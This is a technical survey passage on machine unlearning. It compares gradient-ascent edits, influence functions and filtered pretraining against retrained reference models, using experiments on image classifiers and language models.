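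Two models with equal scores may still react differently to further training. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had reached the same accuracy through different kinds of training, and found that they responded very differently to the same subsequent stage of reinforcement learning. An edit is also further training, so it could reveal a difference in training history that benchmark scores didn't show.

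### Three aims that conflict

Yu and colleagues conclude that three desirable properties of an edit can't all hold when a model has learned in stages:

- The edit works without knowing the model's training history.
- It uses only gradients on the forget set.
- Its result matches the retrained reference.

Their proof covers only gradient ascent in linear regression, and the experiments add two other methods. In both the proof and the experiments, the models being edited have different weights, so a better local edit could in principle use that difference to move each model to its reference. Proving a general impossibility would require two training histories that produce the *same* weights but have different references.

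Adding one example to the toy case provides this. Let C have input (1, −1) and $y = 2$, and let B come last:

| Order | Retrained without B | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | (1.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| C, A, B | (1, −1) | (2.5, 0.5) |

The data, the finished weights and the forget set are the same in both rows, so no local edit that uses only the weights and B can be right in both. Adding A and C as inputs wouldn't help unless the edit also had information about which of them came first.

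It doesn't require stages either, as the averaging model of the first section showed. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study edits that receive only the trained model and the forget set. One of their examples is a classifier that places its threshold at the smallest number with a positive label. The threshold is 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. Deleting the 3 should move the threshold to 5 in the first case and to 8 in the second.

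They prove that such collisions limit how closely any edit of this kind can match retraining. If $N$ datasets give the same model but have well-separated references, the edit must spread its probability over all $N$ references. The error parameter $\epsilon$ in the unlearning guarantee must then be at least about $\log N$, provided the edit changes a model only a little when there is nothing to delete.

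Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model would have to store to avoid the problem. Suppose a threshold classifier learns from 1,000 examples drawn from about a million possible values. For the datasets they construct, the threshold carries about 10 bits of information about the data, but deleting up to 100 examples exactly would require about 1,000 bits. A model that stored its whole training set could meet this requirement, so the impossibility depends on what training discards. Large neural networks memorize some of their data, but nobody yet knows whether an edit could use this to find the right reference.

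Yu and colleagues lean towards giving up the third aim. Methods that use the retain set become computationally demanding as the data becomes more varied, and they see more promise in judging edits by their practical effects. *Position* would keep the stricter definition even where retraining is impractical. It argues that researchers who can't check the match should justify a substitute or claim a different goal, such as not disclosing certain content. A different goal may be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop giving out an address. Someone asking what the model would have been without the data can't drop the third aim, because it is what they want to know. They need the training history, the retained data or both.

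Some of that history may remain in the model. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets in turn. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had to train the classifier on names whose dataset they already knew, so a forget set alone wouldn't be enough to build one.

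Sweeney recovers the training order from the weights. Given two models that had taken one small step on each of two datasets in opposite orders, he could tell which was which 92% of the time. This required both models, both datasets and the starting weights, and the signal faded with further training. Someone who wants to edit a deployed model usually has only that model, because nobody trained another in the opposite order.

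## Experiments that retrain small networks

Most of the results so far come from models simple enough to analyse on paper. Nobody can calculate the retrained weights of a practical neural network that way, but a small image classifier takes so little computation to train that researchers can retrain it many times and directly compare an estimate or an edit with the retrained networks.

### From retraining to an influence estimate in five steps

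Bae and colleagues wanted to know why influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining so badly in neural networks. An influence estimate differs from retraining in several ways at once, so they introduced the differences one at a time. They trained a network on all the data, picked 20 training examples at random, and for each one produced six versions of the network without it:

1. The cold-start version retrains from the original starting weights, for one and a half times as many passes as the original training.
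2. The warm-start version continues from the finished weights for half as many passes as the original training.
3. The proximal version does the same with a penalty on moving away from the finished weights.
4. The fourth version keeps the penalty but tries to preserve the original network's outputs instead of fitting the training labels.
5. The fifth solves a linear approximation of the fourth version's problem.
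6. The last solves that approximation roughly, with a fast iterative method. This is the influence estimate that people use in practice.

The differences between successive versions are called, in order, the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearization error and the solver error. Bae and colleagues measured each as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. Outputs have different scales in different models, so the sizes can be compared only within a row of this table.

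| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
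| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The last two terms are small because deleting one example among thousands is a small change, and a linear approximation is accurate for small changes. The first three have other causes, which don't shrink when the deleted example is less important.

The warm-start gap exists because a network has many solutions. The cold-start run had the same starting weights as the original and, for the original number of passes, the same order of batches. If Bae and colleagues had deleted nothing, the cold-start run would have repeated the original training and then continued, as the warm-start run does. So the gap mostly reflects how far removing one example diverted the training. For ResNet-20, the outputs changed a lot, even though the example was one of 6,000. Kwok and colleagues showed that almost any small change early in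 training can redirect a network, so a large gap may be weak evidence of what the network learned from the example.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which influence functions need because a network's loss is nearly flat in many directions. With the damping of 0.001 used for most of these networks, the estimate moves only an eleventh as far in a direction with curvature 0.0001 as it would without damping.

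The non-convergence gap appears because people usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then continues without the example, most of the change in the outputs comes from the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance, and argue that an influence function is more useful than retraining to the extent that it excludes this effect.

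### The question an influence estimate answers

Bae and colleagues call the fourth version the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the finished weights, $N$ for the number of training examples and $z$ for the deleted one, it is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac1N L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

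The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far an output has moved from the original network's output. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The PBRF therefore describes how the network would change if we raised its loss on one example while keeping its weights, and its outputs on the training data, close to their original values.

The one-weight regression on three points shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. When training stopped early at a weight of 3, retraining without the third point gave 1.5 and the Newton step gave 1. Without the proximity penalty, the PBRF minimizes $3(\theta - 3)^2 - \tfrac12(2\theta - 8)^2$, which also gives 1. The Newton step therefore matches the PBRF exactly, although it misses the retrained weight by 0.5. The influence function again moves the weight too little, giving 2.33, which is a large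 linearization error.

At the finished weights, the first and last terms of the PBRF have zero gradient, so the first step of gradient descent towards the PBRF is an ascent step on the deleted example, as in a gradient-ascent edit. From the second step on, those two terms, which plain ascent lacks, pull the network back.

Bae and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss for five networks that classify handwritten digits. The influence estimates had correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with cold-start retraining and between −0.28 and 0.51 with warm-start retraining. Their correlations with the PBRF were between 0.81 and 0.99, but the rank correlations were lower for some networks, including one at 0.52.

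The correlations with retraining were low partly because each retrained network had trained for longer than the original it was compared with. In a further test, Bae and colleagues also trained the original network on all the data for the same extra time and subtracted the effect of that training. The correlation with warm-start retraining rose from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings. A leave-one-out experiment evidently needs a control run of equal length.

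Noise is probably another reason. Bae and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 with single cold-start runs on concrete-strength data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over many seeds and showed that such a low correlation with single runs doesn't rule out a good estimate of the average.

Deleting one example at a time also makes the linear approximation look more accurate than it is for larger deletions. When Bae and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the data, the linearization error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply. An influence estimate for a large forget set may therefore answer neither question well.

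### A hundred edited classifiers against a hundred retrained ones

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent itself, comparing groups of networks so that random variation between retraining runs would not determine the result. They trained ResNet-9 classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three of the sets were random, and the other six contained images that strongly influence the network's predictions.

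The experiment tested 35 combinations of learning rate and duration for ascent (seven rates and five durations) and 48 combinations for descent-ascent. Each combination was applied to 100 original networks, and the results were compared with 100 networks retrained without the forget set.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use KLoM, the divergence of margins introduced earlier. If the two groups' margins on an image were normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages were $d$ standard deviations apart, the score would be $d^2/2$. A difference of one standard deviation would score 0.5, and three would score 4.5. They report the 95th percentile over the images in a set, so an edit scores well only if the two groups' margins match closely on nearly every image.

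An unedited network already has a low score on retained and held-out images, because retraining barely changes its predictions there. Its score on the forget set is high. A successful edit would lower the forget-set score without changing the others. Most runs instead either stayed close to the original on every set or damaged the network so badly that all the scores rose.

The outcome depended heavily on the forget set. For one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For random images, some ascent runs improved the forget-set score but significantly damaged the network. The best results came from descent-ascent on a set chosen by the second-strongest pattern of influence. Some of those runs successfully unlearned 0.2% of the data without breaking the network, using about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

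One likely reason there is so little between an edit that does nothing and one that breaks the model is that ascent speeds up as it goes. In a linear classifier with the logistic loss, suppose the learning rate is such that each ascent step lowers the margin $m$ of the forgotten example by $1/(1 + e^m)$. Lowering the margin from 7 to 1 then takes about 1,100 steps, but lowering it from 1 to −5 takes only about nine more. If the example's margin would be 1 after retraining without it, an edit of 1,000 steps leaves the margin well above that value, and an edit of 1,110 steps takes it far below.

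Mavrothalassitis and colleagues blame the statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set, which their proofs also rely on. The experiments fit that explanation but don't isolate it, because influential images differ from random ones in other ways, such as how far retraining moves the predictions, and that alone could make them harder to forget.

### Choosing the best run afterwards

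With ten random images to forget, some ascent runs seemed to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". Ascent usually starts with the forget-set loss below the retrained level and, if it continues, ends far above it, so the loss has to cross that level at some point. Among 35 combinations of learning rate and duration, one or two probably stopped near it. This is more likely with ten images than with 500, because fewer images have to be near their retrained levels at the same time.

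Finding the lucky run among the 35 edited models requires comparing them all with retrained networks, which someone trying to avoid retraining doesn't have. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should fix the rule for choosing a run in advance, or at least choose without looking at the final score. They report every run instead of only the best one. A method's success would be much more convincing if its settings had been chosen on other forget sets rather than on the one used to judge it.

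An easy dataset can also make an edit look better than it is. For handwritten digits, the unedited networks scored about the same on the forget set as on the retained images, even when the forget set was 10% of the data (1.79 against 1.65). Many digits are near-duplicates, so a network that never saw one of them handles it almost the same way as a network that did. An edit that takes tiny steps then looks excellent. Before testing an edit, it is worth checking that the original and retrained models differ more on the forget set than elsewhere.

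The scores are also reliable only with many networks. With 20 or 50 in each group, even the original and retrained networks seemed to differ a lot on retained and held-out images, where they should be alike. The distributions did not stabilize until each group had about 80.

### A different target for every example

Even if the stopping rule were fixed in advance, the right loss to stop at would still be unknown and would differ between examples. Georgiev and colleagues credit this "missing targets" problem to earlier work by Hayes and colleagues.

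Suppose the forget set holds two photographs of ships. One is typical, and a network retrained without them would give the right answer a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The other was taken from an odd angle, and the retrained network would give the right answer a probability of only 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. The original network fits both almost perfectly. If ascent raises both losses at the same rate and stops when their average matches the retrained network's 0.63, both photographs end up with a probability of about 0.53, which is far too low for the first and too high for the second.

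Sometimes no gradient ascent is needed, as when the text to be forgotten is a software licence with other copies in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues point out that retraining might even raise the loss on a retained copy, although gradient-ascent methods try to keep that loss low.

They followed individual images through ten passes of SCRUB, a popular method that also raises the forget-set loss while trying to protect the rest of the model. For each image they fitted a normal curve to the outputs of retrained networks and checked how plausible the edited networks' average output was under that curve. Different images reached the plausible range after different numbers of passes, and many then left it again, so no single stopping time suited them all.

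If missing targets are the obstacle, supplying them should remove it. Georgiev and colleagues tested this by training the original network to match the retrained networks' outputs on some of the training data, including the forget set. The edited networks also resembled retrained ones on images outside that sample, so the original network's weights were a workable starting point once the edit had targets. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the targets, because matching outputs also replaces ascent with an objective that has a natural stopping point.

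This would be pointless in practice because it needs the retrained outputs, so Georgiev and colleagues predict them. They train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that gives each training image a coefficient for its effect on a particular output. If a photograph has a margin of 6 and the coefficients of the forgotten images add up to 2, the predicted target is 4. Editing towards predicted targets worked nearly as well as editing towards the true ones. The edit is quick, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues doubt that the method scales once the computation needed for the predictions is included.

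### Equal predictions that part after one update

Matching outputs may not be enough if someone trains the edited model further. For example, Lee and colleagues found that a language model relearned Korean too quickly. Dolgova and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen.

A network can be divided into a representation $\phi(x)$, the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, and a head, the last layer's weights. Suppose the retrained model represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the edited model represents both as (1, 0). Both heads have weights (1, 1), so both models predict 1 for both inputs. Each head is then trained for one step on the first input, with a target of 0, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.5. Both models' predictions for the first input fall to 0.5. For the second input, the retrained model still predicts 1, but the edited model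 predicts 0.5 because it represents both inputs identically, so any change to its head changes both predictions equally.

In general, one step on input $x_i$ changes the prediction for $x_j$ in proportion to the inner product $\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)$. Proposition 3.1 adds up the disagreements over all possible updates. If two models agree on $N$ inputs before the step, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\lVert F^+_{\text{retr},i} - F^+_{\text{edit},i} \rVert^2}{\eta^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2} = \big\lVert \Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^\top - \Phi_{\text{edit}}\Phi_{\text{edit}}^\top \big\rVert^2$$

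Here $F^+_i$ holds a model's predictions on all the inputs after one step on $x_i$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the representations. The right-hand side compares the two models' tables of inner products. In the example, the tables differ by 1 in two places, so both sides equal 2.

A difference in representation is harmless if it leaves every inner product the same, as rotating all the representations would. Any other difference will make the predictions differ after an update on at least one of the inputs. The proposition assumes that the representation stays frozen and that the predictions agree exactly before the update. No practical edit achieves that exact agreement.

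### Measuring which features an edit recovers

To test whether real edits have this problem, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. They removed one class from each group, or 20% of the data, and trained 20 networks with different seeds for each condition. They tested eight editing methods but not plain gradient ascent. The closest to it was NegGrad+, a form of descent-ascent.

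Their measure identifies features that recur across the retrained networks. They use principal component analysis to split each network's responses to a shared set of images into independent patterns, such as one that is high for round objects and low for others. They keep the 75 strongest patterns from each network and group those that correlate across networks. Each group counts as one feature, and its strength $w_t$ is the average variance of its patterns.

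For each retrained feature, they then find the highest correlation $\rho_t$ with any pattern in the edited networks. The penalty for that feature is

$$d_t = \sqrt{1 - \min(1,\, \rho_t/\gamma)^2}$$

which is 0 if the correlation reaches a threshold $\gamma$ and 1 if nothing in the edited networks resembles the feature. The feature discrepancy combines the penalties, giving stronger features more weight:

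$$D = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

If the retrained networks had two features with strengths 4 and 3, and the edited networks completely lacked the weaker one, $D$ would be 0.6. Swapping the roles of the two groups measures features that the edited networks have and the retrained ones lack.

The measure is lenient because one good match among the 1,500 patterns from 20 edited networks counts as recovery, even if the other 19 networks lack the feature or the matched feature has the wrong strength.

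Retraining removed features and added new ones in about equal measure, as the XOR construction suggested it might. On the forgotten images, none of the eight methods produced features close to those of the retrained network. Some edited networks stayed near the original, and others moved far from it but in a different direction from retraining.

### Reusing the edited networks

Dolgova and colleagues then froze each representation and trained a new head to recognize 102 kinds of flower. The table gives the accuracy of six of the methods before and after this change of task. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, the random-labels method trains on forgotten images with random labels, SalUn updates only selected weights, and representation unlearning alters the representation directly.

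| Network | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | Feature discrepancy on flowers | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Influence-function edit | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
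| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

NegGrad+ matches the retrained network exactly on the forget set and comes within 3.4 points of it on the test set, but it loses 5.9 points on flowers, and the random-labels method loses 14.8. The unedited network scored 89.7%, so both it and the retrained network can recognize flowers. The losses therefore occur because the edits damage the network, not because they forget too little.

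For the same reason, a good score on flowers is not evidence of unlearning. The influence-function edit scores best of the eight methods because it barely changed the network, and the edited network still recognizes every image it was meant to forget.

Across the eight methods, accuracy on flowers falls steadily as the feature discrepancy rises, except that NegGrad+ has a larger discrepancy than SalUn and fine-tuning but transfers better than both. The measure is thus least reliable for NegGrad+, the method that uses gradient ascent.

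A second test checks whether knowledge survived the edit. Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on the retain set plus half of the forgotten images, then tested them on the whole forget set. Networks with a larger feature mismatch, counted in both directions, generally ended further from the retrained network's accuracy. The influence-function edit and the unedited network formed a separate cluster, which is consistent with both having kept features that make the forgotten classes easy to relearn. When the new heads were trained only on the retain set, every method, including the influence-function edit, scored 0% on the forgotten classes, so all of them would have passed a test that used only those heads.

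These correlations could have another common cause, such as general damage to the network. To check, Dolgova and colleagues copied the missing features from retrained networks into the networks that SalUn had edited. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, but adding random features did not. For relearning, they also removed features that the retrained networks lacked, which brought the results much closer to those of retraining. Adding random features while making the same removals also helped, but less. The mismatch in features is therefore at least part of the cause. The repair needs features from a retrained network, so it can't replace retraining.

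The pattern was similar for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, including when the forget set contained only the 4.6% of images that showed sea life on a blue background or plants on a green one. Most edited versions of a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers stayed close to the original network.

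## Experiments on language models with a matched retrained reference

Training a hundred copies of a language model usually takes too much compute, so researchers who want a retrained reference look for ways to produce one with less. Yang and Yeung taught a finished model a few new facts and then tried to remove some of them. To make a reference, they had to repeat only that short last stage of training, so they could train one for every model they tested.

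### Four facts to forget and four to keep

To make each original model, Yang and Yeung trained a published base model for another 200 to 250 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text mixed with four facts to forget and four to keep, each in three wordings. The facts are nonsense statements with a made-up subject, relation and object, so no published model can have learned them already. The reference was trained on the same stream without the four facts to forget. Yang and Yeung repeated this for nine models with between 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each, which gave 45 model-seed cells, each with its own original and reference.

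They edited each original model in 16 or 20 ways, producing 820 edited models. Gradient ascent and NPO raise the loss on the forget set while continuing to train on the retained facts. The other methods are meant to restore earlier behaviour. KL reversion trains the model to match the base model's outputs on the forgotten facts and its own earlier outputs on the retained ones. Task-vector negation trains a copy of the base model on only the facts to forget, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. A masking method, which works on only some of the architectures, switches off selected weights. All the restoring methods use the base model, a piece of training history that is not available to a local edit.

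Going back to the base model would not work because it never learned the retained facts. Its loss on them was 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

### Distance from the reference

On the wordings used in training, the models edited by gradient ascent or NPO ended with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 5 to 7 from the reference. For the models edited by KL reversion or task-vector negation, the divergence was about 2 to 4.

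Part of this difference may come from the edited models fitting the retained facts more closely than the reference does, rather than from forgetting. The divergence is averaged over forgotten and retained answers, and the ascent methods kept training on the retained facts until the loss on them was close to zero, far below the reference's.

The measure has a more serious weakness, which Yang and Yeung found by asking about the forgotten facts in new wordings. Among edited models that looked adequate on the trained wordings, the loss on these reworded questions was on average 2.82 nats (natural-log units) lower than expected for facts a model never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. These models had mostly stopped giving the answer to the questions used in the edit, but they could still give it when the question was reworded.

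Yang and Yeung built a screening test from this comparison. It rejects an edited model if the model's loss on new wordings of the forgotten facts has risen significantly less than its loss on similar facts it never saw. The test rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. It rejected 77 to 87% of the models edited by gradient ascent, NPO or KL reversion. The methods that work directly on the weights more often made the model forget the facts across wordings, but they damaged the retained facts more.

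So the advantage of the restoring methods depends on the measure. When Yang and Yeung required edited models to be close to the reference on new wordings, with little other damage, only 38 of the 820 passed. Masking did best, at 16% of its models. About 4% passed for each of gradient ascent, NPO and task-vector negation, and none passed for KL reversion, although it had done well on the trained wordings. These results are weak support for gradient ascent, but they don't show that it is worse than every alternative.

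### How much two retrainings differ

Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times for one model in each family to find how closely an edit could be expected to match it. In the median family, the loss on new wordings differed between two rebuilt references by less than 0.93 nats for 90% of facts, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This figure ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with Qwen the highest. These estimates are rough because each model had only three rebuilds and four forgotten facts.

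Retraining noise can't explain the 2.82 nats above. Differences between retrainings go in both directions and should mostly cancel in an average over hundreds of facts, whereas the edited models consistently remembered too much. But the noise affects how many edits seem to succeed. Yang and Yeung allowed each model family a tolerance equal to its retraining noise, and 29 of the 38 successful edits came from Qwen, where the tolerance was widest. Only four of the 38 would pass if every family had the smallest tolerance.

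They had first tried fixed limits, allowing a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts and a similarly small amount of lasting damage after the model relearned the forgotten ones. Only three edited models passed, but so did only one of the 45 references. Even the original models, which had trained on the retained facts, usually exceeded the 0.5-nat limit on them. The limits were too strict for these models. Without testing the references, they might have concluded instead that almost no edit works.

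### Choosing an edit without the reference

Someone with 820 edited models and no retrained reference has to choose among them using other measurements. Yang and Yeung's identifiability theorem gives a condition under which this is possible.

Let $\tau$ be the reference's loss on the forget set. Let $X$ be everything the chooser can observe, which here means each edited model's loss on the forget set, the original model's losses on facts it never learned, and a damage score for each edited model. To get the damage score, they teach the edited model the forgotten facts again and measure how far it then is from the original on other text. An edited model counts as adequate if it is close to the reference and its forget-set loss is at least $\tau$. The theorem says that a rule for always choosing an adequate model from $X$ exists if and only if

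$$\tau = g(X)$$

for some function $g$, in every situation the rule has to handle.

One direction of the proof shows that if $X$ determines $\tau$, the rule is to discard every edited model whose forget-set loss is below $\tau$ and choose the one with the lowest damage score from the rest. This works because Yang and Yeung assume that the chosen model is close to the reference. They call the assumption strong, and this half of the theorem depends mostly on it.

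The proof of the other direction, like the earlier proofs that an effect is not identifiable, uses two situations that look the same to the chooser. Suppose one edited model has a forget-set loss of 8 and another a loss of 1. In one situation, nothing in the retain set bears on the forgotten fact, and the reference's loss is 8. In the other, two retained facts together imply it, and the reference's loss is 1. If all the measurements in $X$ are the same in both situations, any fixed rule picks the same edited model both times and is wrong at least once. Here Yang and Yeung assume that no edited model is adequate in both situations, which is reasonable when the two values of $\tau$ are far apart but not when they are close.

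The theorem covers only choosers who see $X$. Someone who can read the retain set might notice that it implies the fact, and someone who can inspect the weights or repeat part of the training might also do better. But output tests alone can miss knowledge that a model keeps. In 12 of the 45 cells, an original model passed all the tests after Yang and Yeung only lowered its scores for the forgotten answers by a fixed amount.

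### When the retained data give the answer away

The model's loss on facts it never learned is the natural guide for choosing $\tau$. If the forgotten facts are as hard to guess as those facts, the reference should have about the same loss on both sets. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule relies on the same idea, comparing a forgotten passage with text the model has never seen. The idea works for nonsense facts because nothing else in the data hints at them.

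The screening test fails on TOFU. Yang and Yeung used Phi-1.5 and the published reference model, which was trained without 20 of the 200 invented authors. The reference's loss on questions about those 20 was only about 0.5 to 2, while the loss on new questions meant to represent never-learned facts was about 8. Answers about the invented authors share a style, so a model trained on the other 180 can predict much of an answer about one of the missing 20. The test therefore required a higher loss than retraining would produce, and it rejected all 16 edited models with each of three seeds.

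Some of the gap may come from the choice of new questions. If GPT-4 wrote questions about another 20 invented authors in the same way, the reference's loss on them should be about the same as its loss on the questions about the missing authors. The original model's loss on these new questions might then be a fair guide to $\tau$. Better questions would not help when particular retained documents imply a missing fact, because no retained documents would imply a newly invented one.

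Yang and Yeung also tested implied facts directly by varying how strongly the retained facts implied the forgotten ones through chains of aliases. They trained a reference for each case, and estimated how much it would still know by giving the base model the supporting retained text along with the question. The estimated gap between the reference's loss and the original's had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap, and was off by 1.7 nats on average. The estimate is good enough to identify facts that are easy to infer, provided someone knows which retained text supports them, but too rough to determine exactly where an edit should stop.

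Large text collections contain many hints that can help a model complete a passage it never saw in full. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages and pretrained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Many of these had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern that a model could continue, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

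The target therefore depends on what is deleted. Removing only a passage and removing it along with everything that overlaps with it are different counterfactuals, and the forget-set loss that is right for one can be badly wrong for the other.

### Stopping short and running past

TOFU still allows a direct comparison when the reference is available. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 14 editing methods to Llama-3 models of three sizes. They measured the log-probability of the correct next token minus that of the most likely alternative, at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the edited model still favoured the correct token more than the reference did. The exception was a descent-ascent edit of the largest model, after which the model had lost most of its general ability.

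Yin and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent separately. It went past the reference's level and kept going, and the model's general ability collapsed within tens of steps. They attribute the difference to a slowdown, built into NPO and some of the other methods but not plain ascent, that lets training on the retain set hold those methods above the reference's level.

This doesn't fully agree with Yang and Yeung, who found that NPO overshot the reference's loss. The two studies used different models and facts, and a single uncertain token can behave differently from a whole answer. Whether a method stops too early or too late probably depends on the setting.

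Yin and colleagues wanted edits that someone could not easily undo by training on a few forgotten examples. They added a term that keeps pushing the correct token down, with the reference's margin as its anchor. The edited models relearned less, but on the smallest Llama model their margins ended an average of 30.8 nats below the reference's, having previously been above it by far more.

Such overshooting can be obvious in the output. Gu, Du and colleagues report in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) that models edited with ascent-based methods tend to answer questions about the forgotten topic with repeated symbols. A model that had never seen the pairs about Carmen Montenegro would more likely name some other genre in a normal sentence.

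### Filtering before pretraining or editing afterwards

In most experiments so far, the knowledge to be removed was introduced at the end of training. When it is part of pretraining, building the reference model requires a whole pretraining run, which a few groups have done.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included a set of inserted texts, such as book passages and invented biographies. The largest pair had 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, of which the inserted texts made up 0.016%. They tried to remove half of the texts that the model had seen 256 times each, while keeping the other half. None of the three editing methods brought the removed half to the level of the model that never saw it without also damaging the kept half. Using the kept texts in the edit did not change the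 general pattern.

Wei and colleagues approximated a retrained reference by combining two models' scores. They took the score on the removed texts from the model without insertions, which was trained on neither half, and all other scores from the original model. A model retrained on the kept half might do slightly better on the removed texts than this target, because both halves come from the same sources. That difference wouldn't account for the damage to performance on the kept texts.

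Other groups filter a whole topic out of the pretraining data, compare the resulting model with one edited after training, and then train both on the topic to see how quickly it returns. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Because filtering left less data, the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The main edit, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activations on the topic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Both papers used RMU for the edit, which pushes the activations towards a random direction.

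| Study | Largest model | Further training before the topic returned |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, over ten times as much as edited ones |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as the edited one |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering, 13 million after editing |

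Before this further training, the edited models often showed no more knowledge of the topic than the filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that the two kinds scored about the same on ordinary tests. Rathi and Radford's edited model started with a much higher loss on medical text than their filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues also found that training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any knowledge of the topic.

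These edits aren't gradient ascent, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. Lee and colleagues included a descent-ascent edit in their experiments on Korean and arithmetic, and the edited model also relearned much faster than a model trained on filtered data. They then trained a new network from random weights to copy the edited model's outputs. The new network didn't pick up most of the knowledge left in the edited model, so it relearned far more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as the model trained on filtered data.

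Gradient ascent can make a model relearn too slowly, so slow relearning alone does not prove a match. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and then used some of them for an ascent step after every 50 ordinary steps. The loss on general text ended almost the same as it did without the ascent steps.

In the largest model, with about a billion weights, filtering alone raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 nats compared with an unfiltered model. Adding ascent raised it by 4.09. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered one, and the model with ascent needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Slower relearning is useful to a developer who wants to keep people from restoring a dangerous skill, but a model that had never read the medical documents would learn from them much sooner.

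## Ranking training data by influence

Someone tracing toxic output to one of several datasets only needs to rank the datasets by influence, and that ranking can be correct even when the edited model is far from matching the retrained one. Suppose retraining without dataset A, B or C would raise the loss on toxic sentences by 0.30, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively, while gradient ascent on each raises it by 9, 4 or 1. The increases from gradient ascent are all at least 20 times too large, but the ranking is correct.

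Now suppose ascent on C also happens to damage the model's grammar, so the loss rises by 5 instead of 1. C then ranks above B. Write the ascent result for dataset $k$ as $cI_k + e_k$, where $I_k$ is the true effect, $c$ is a positive scale shared by all the datasets and $e_k$ is the remaining error. B stays above C as long as

$$c\,(I_B - I_C) > e_C - e_B$$

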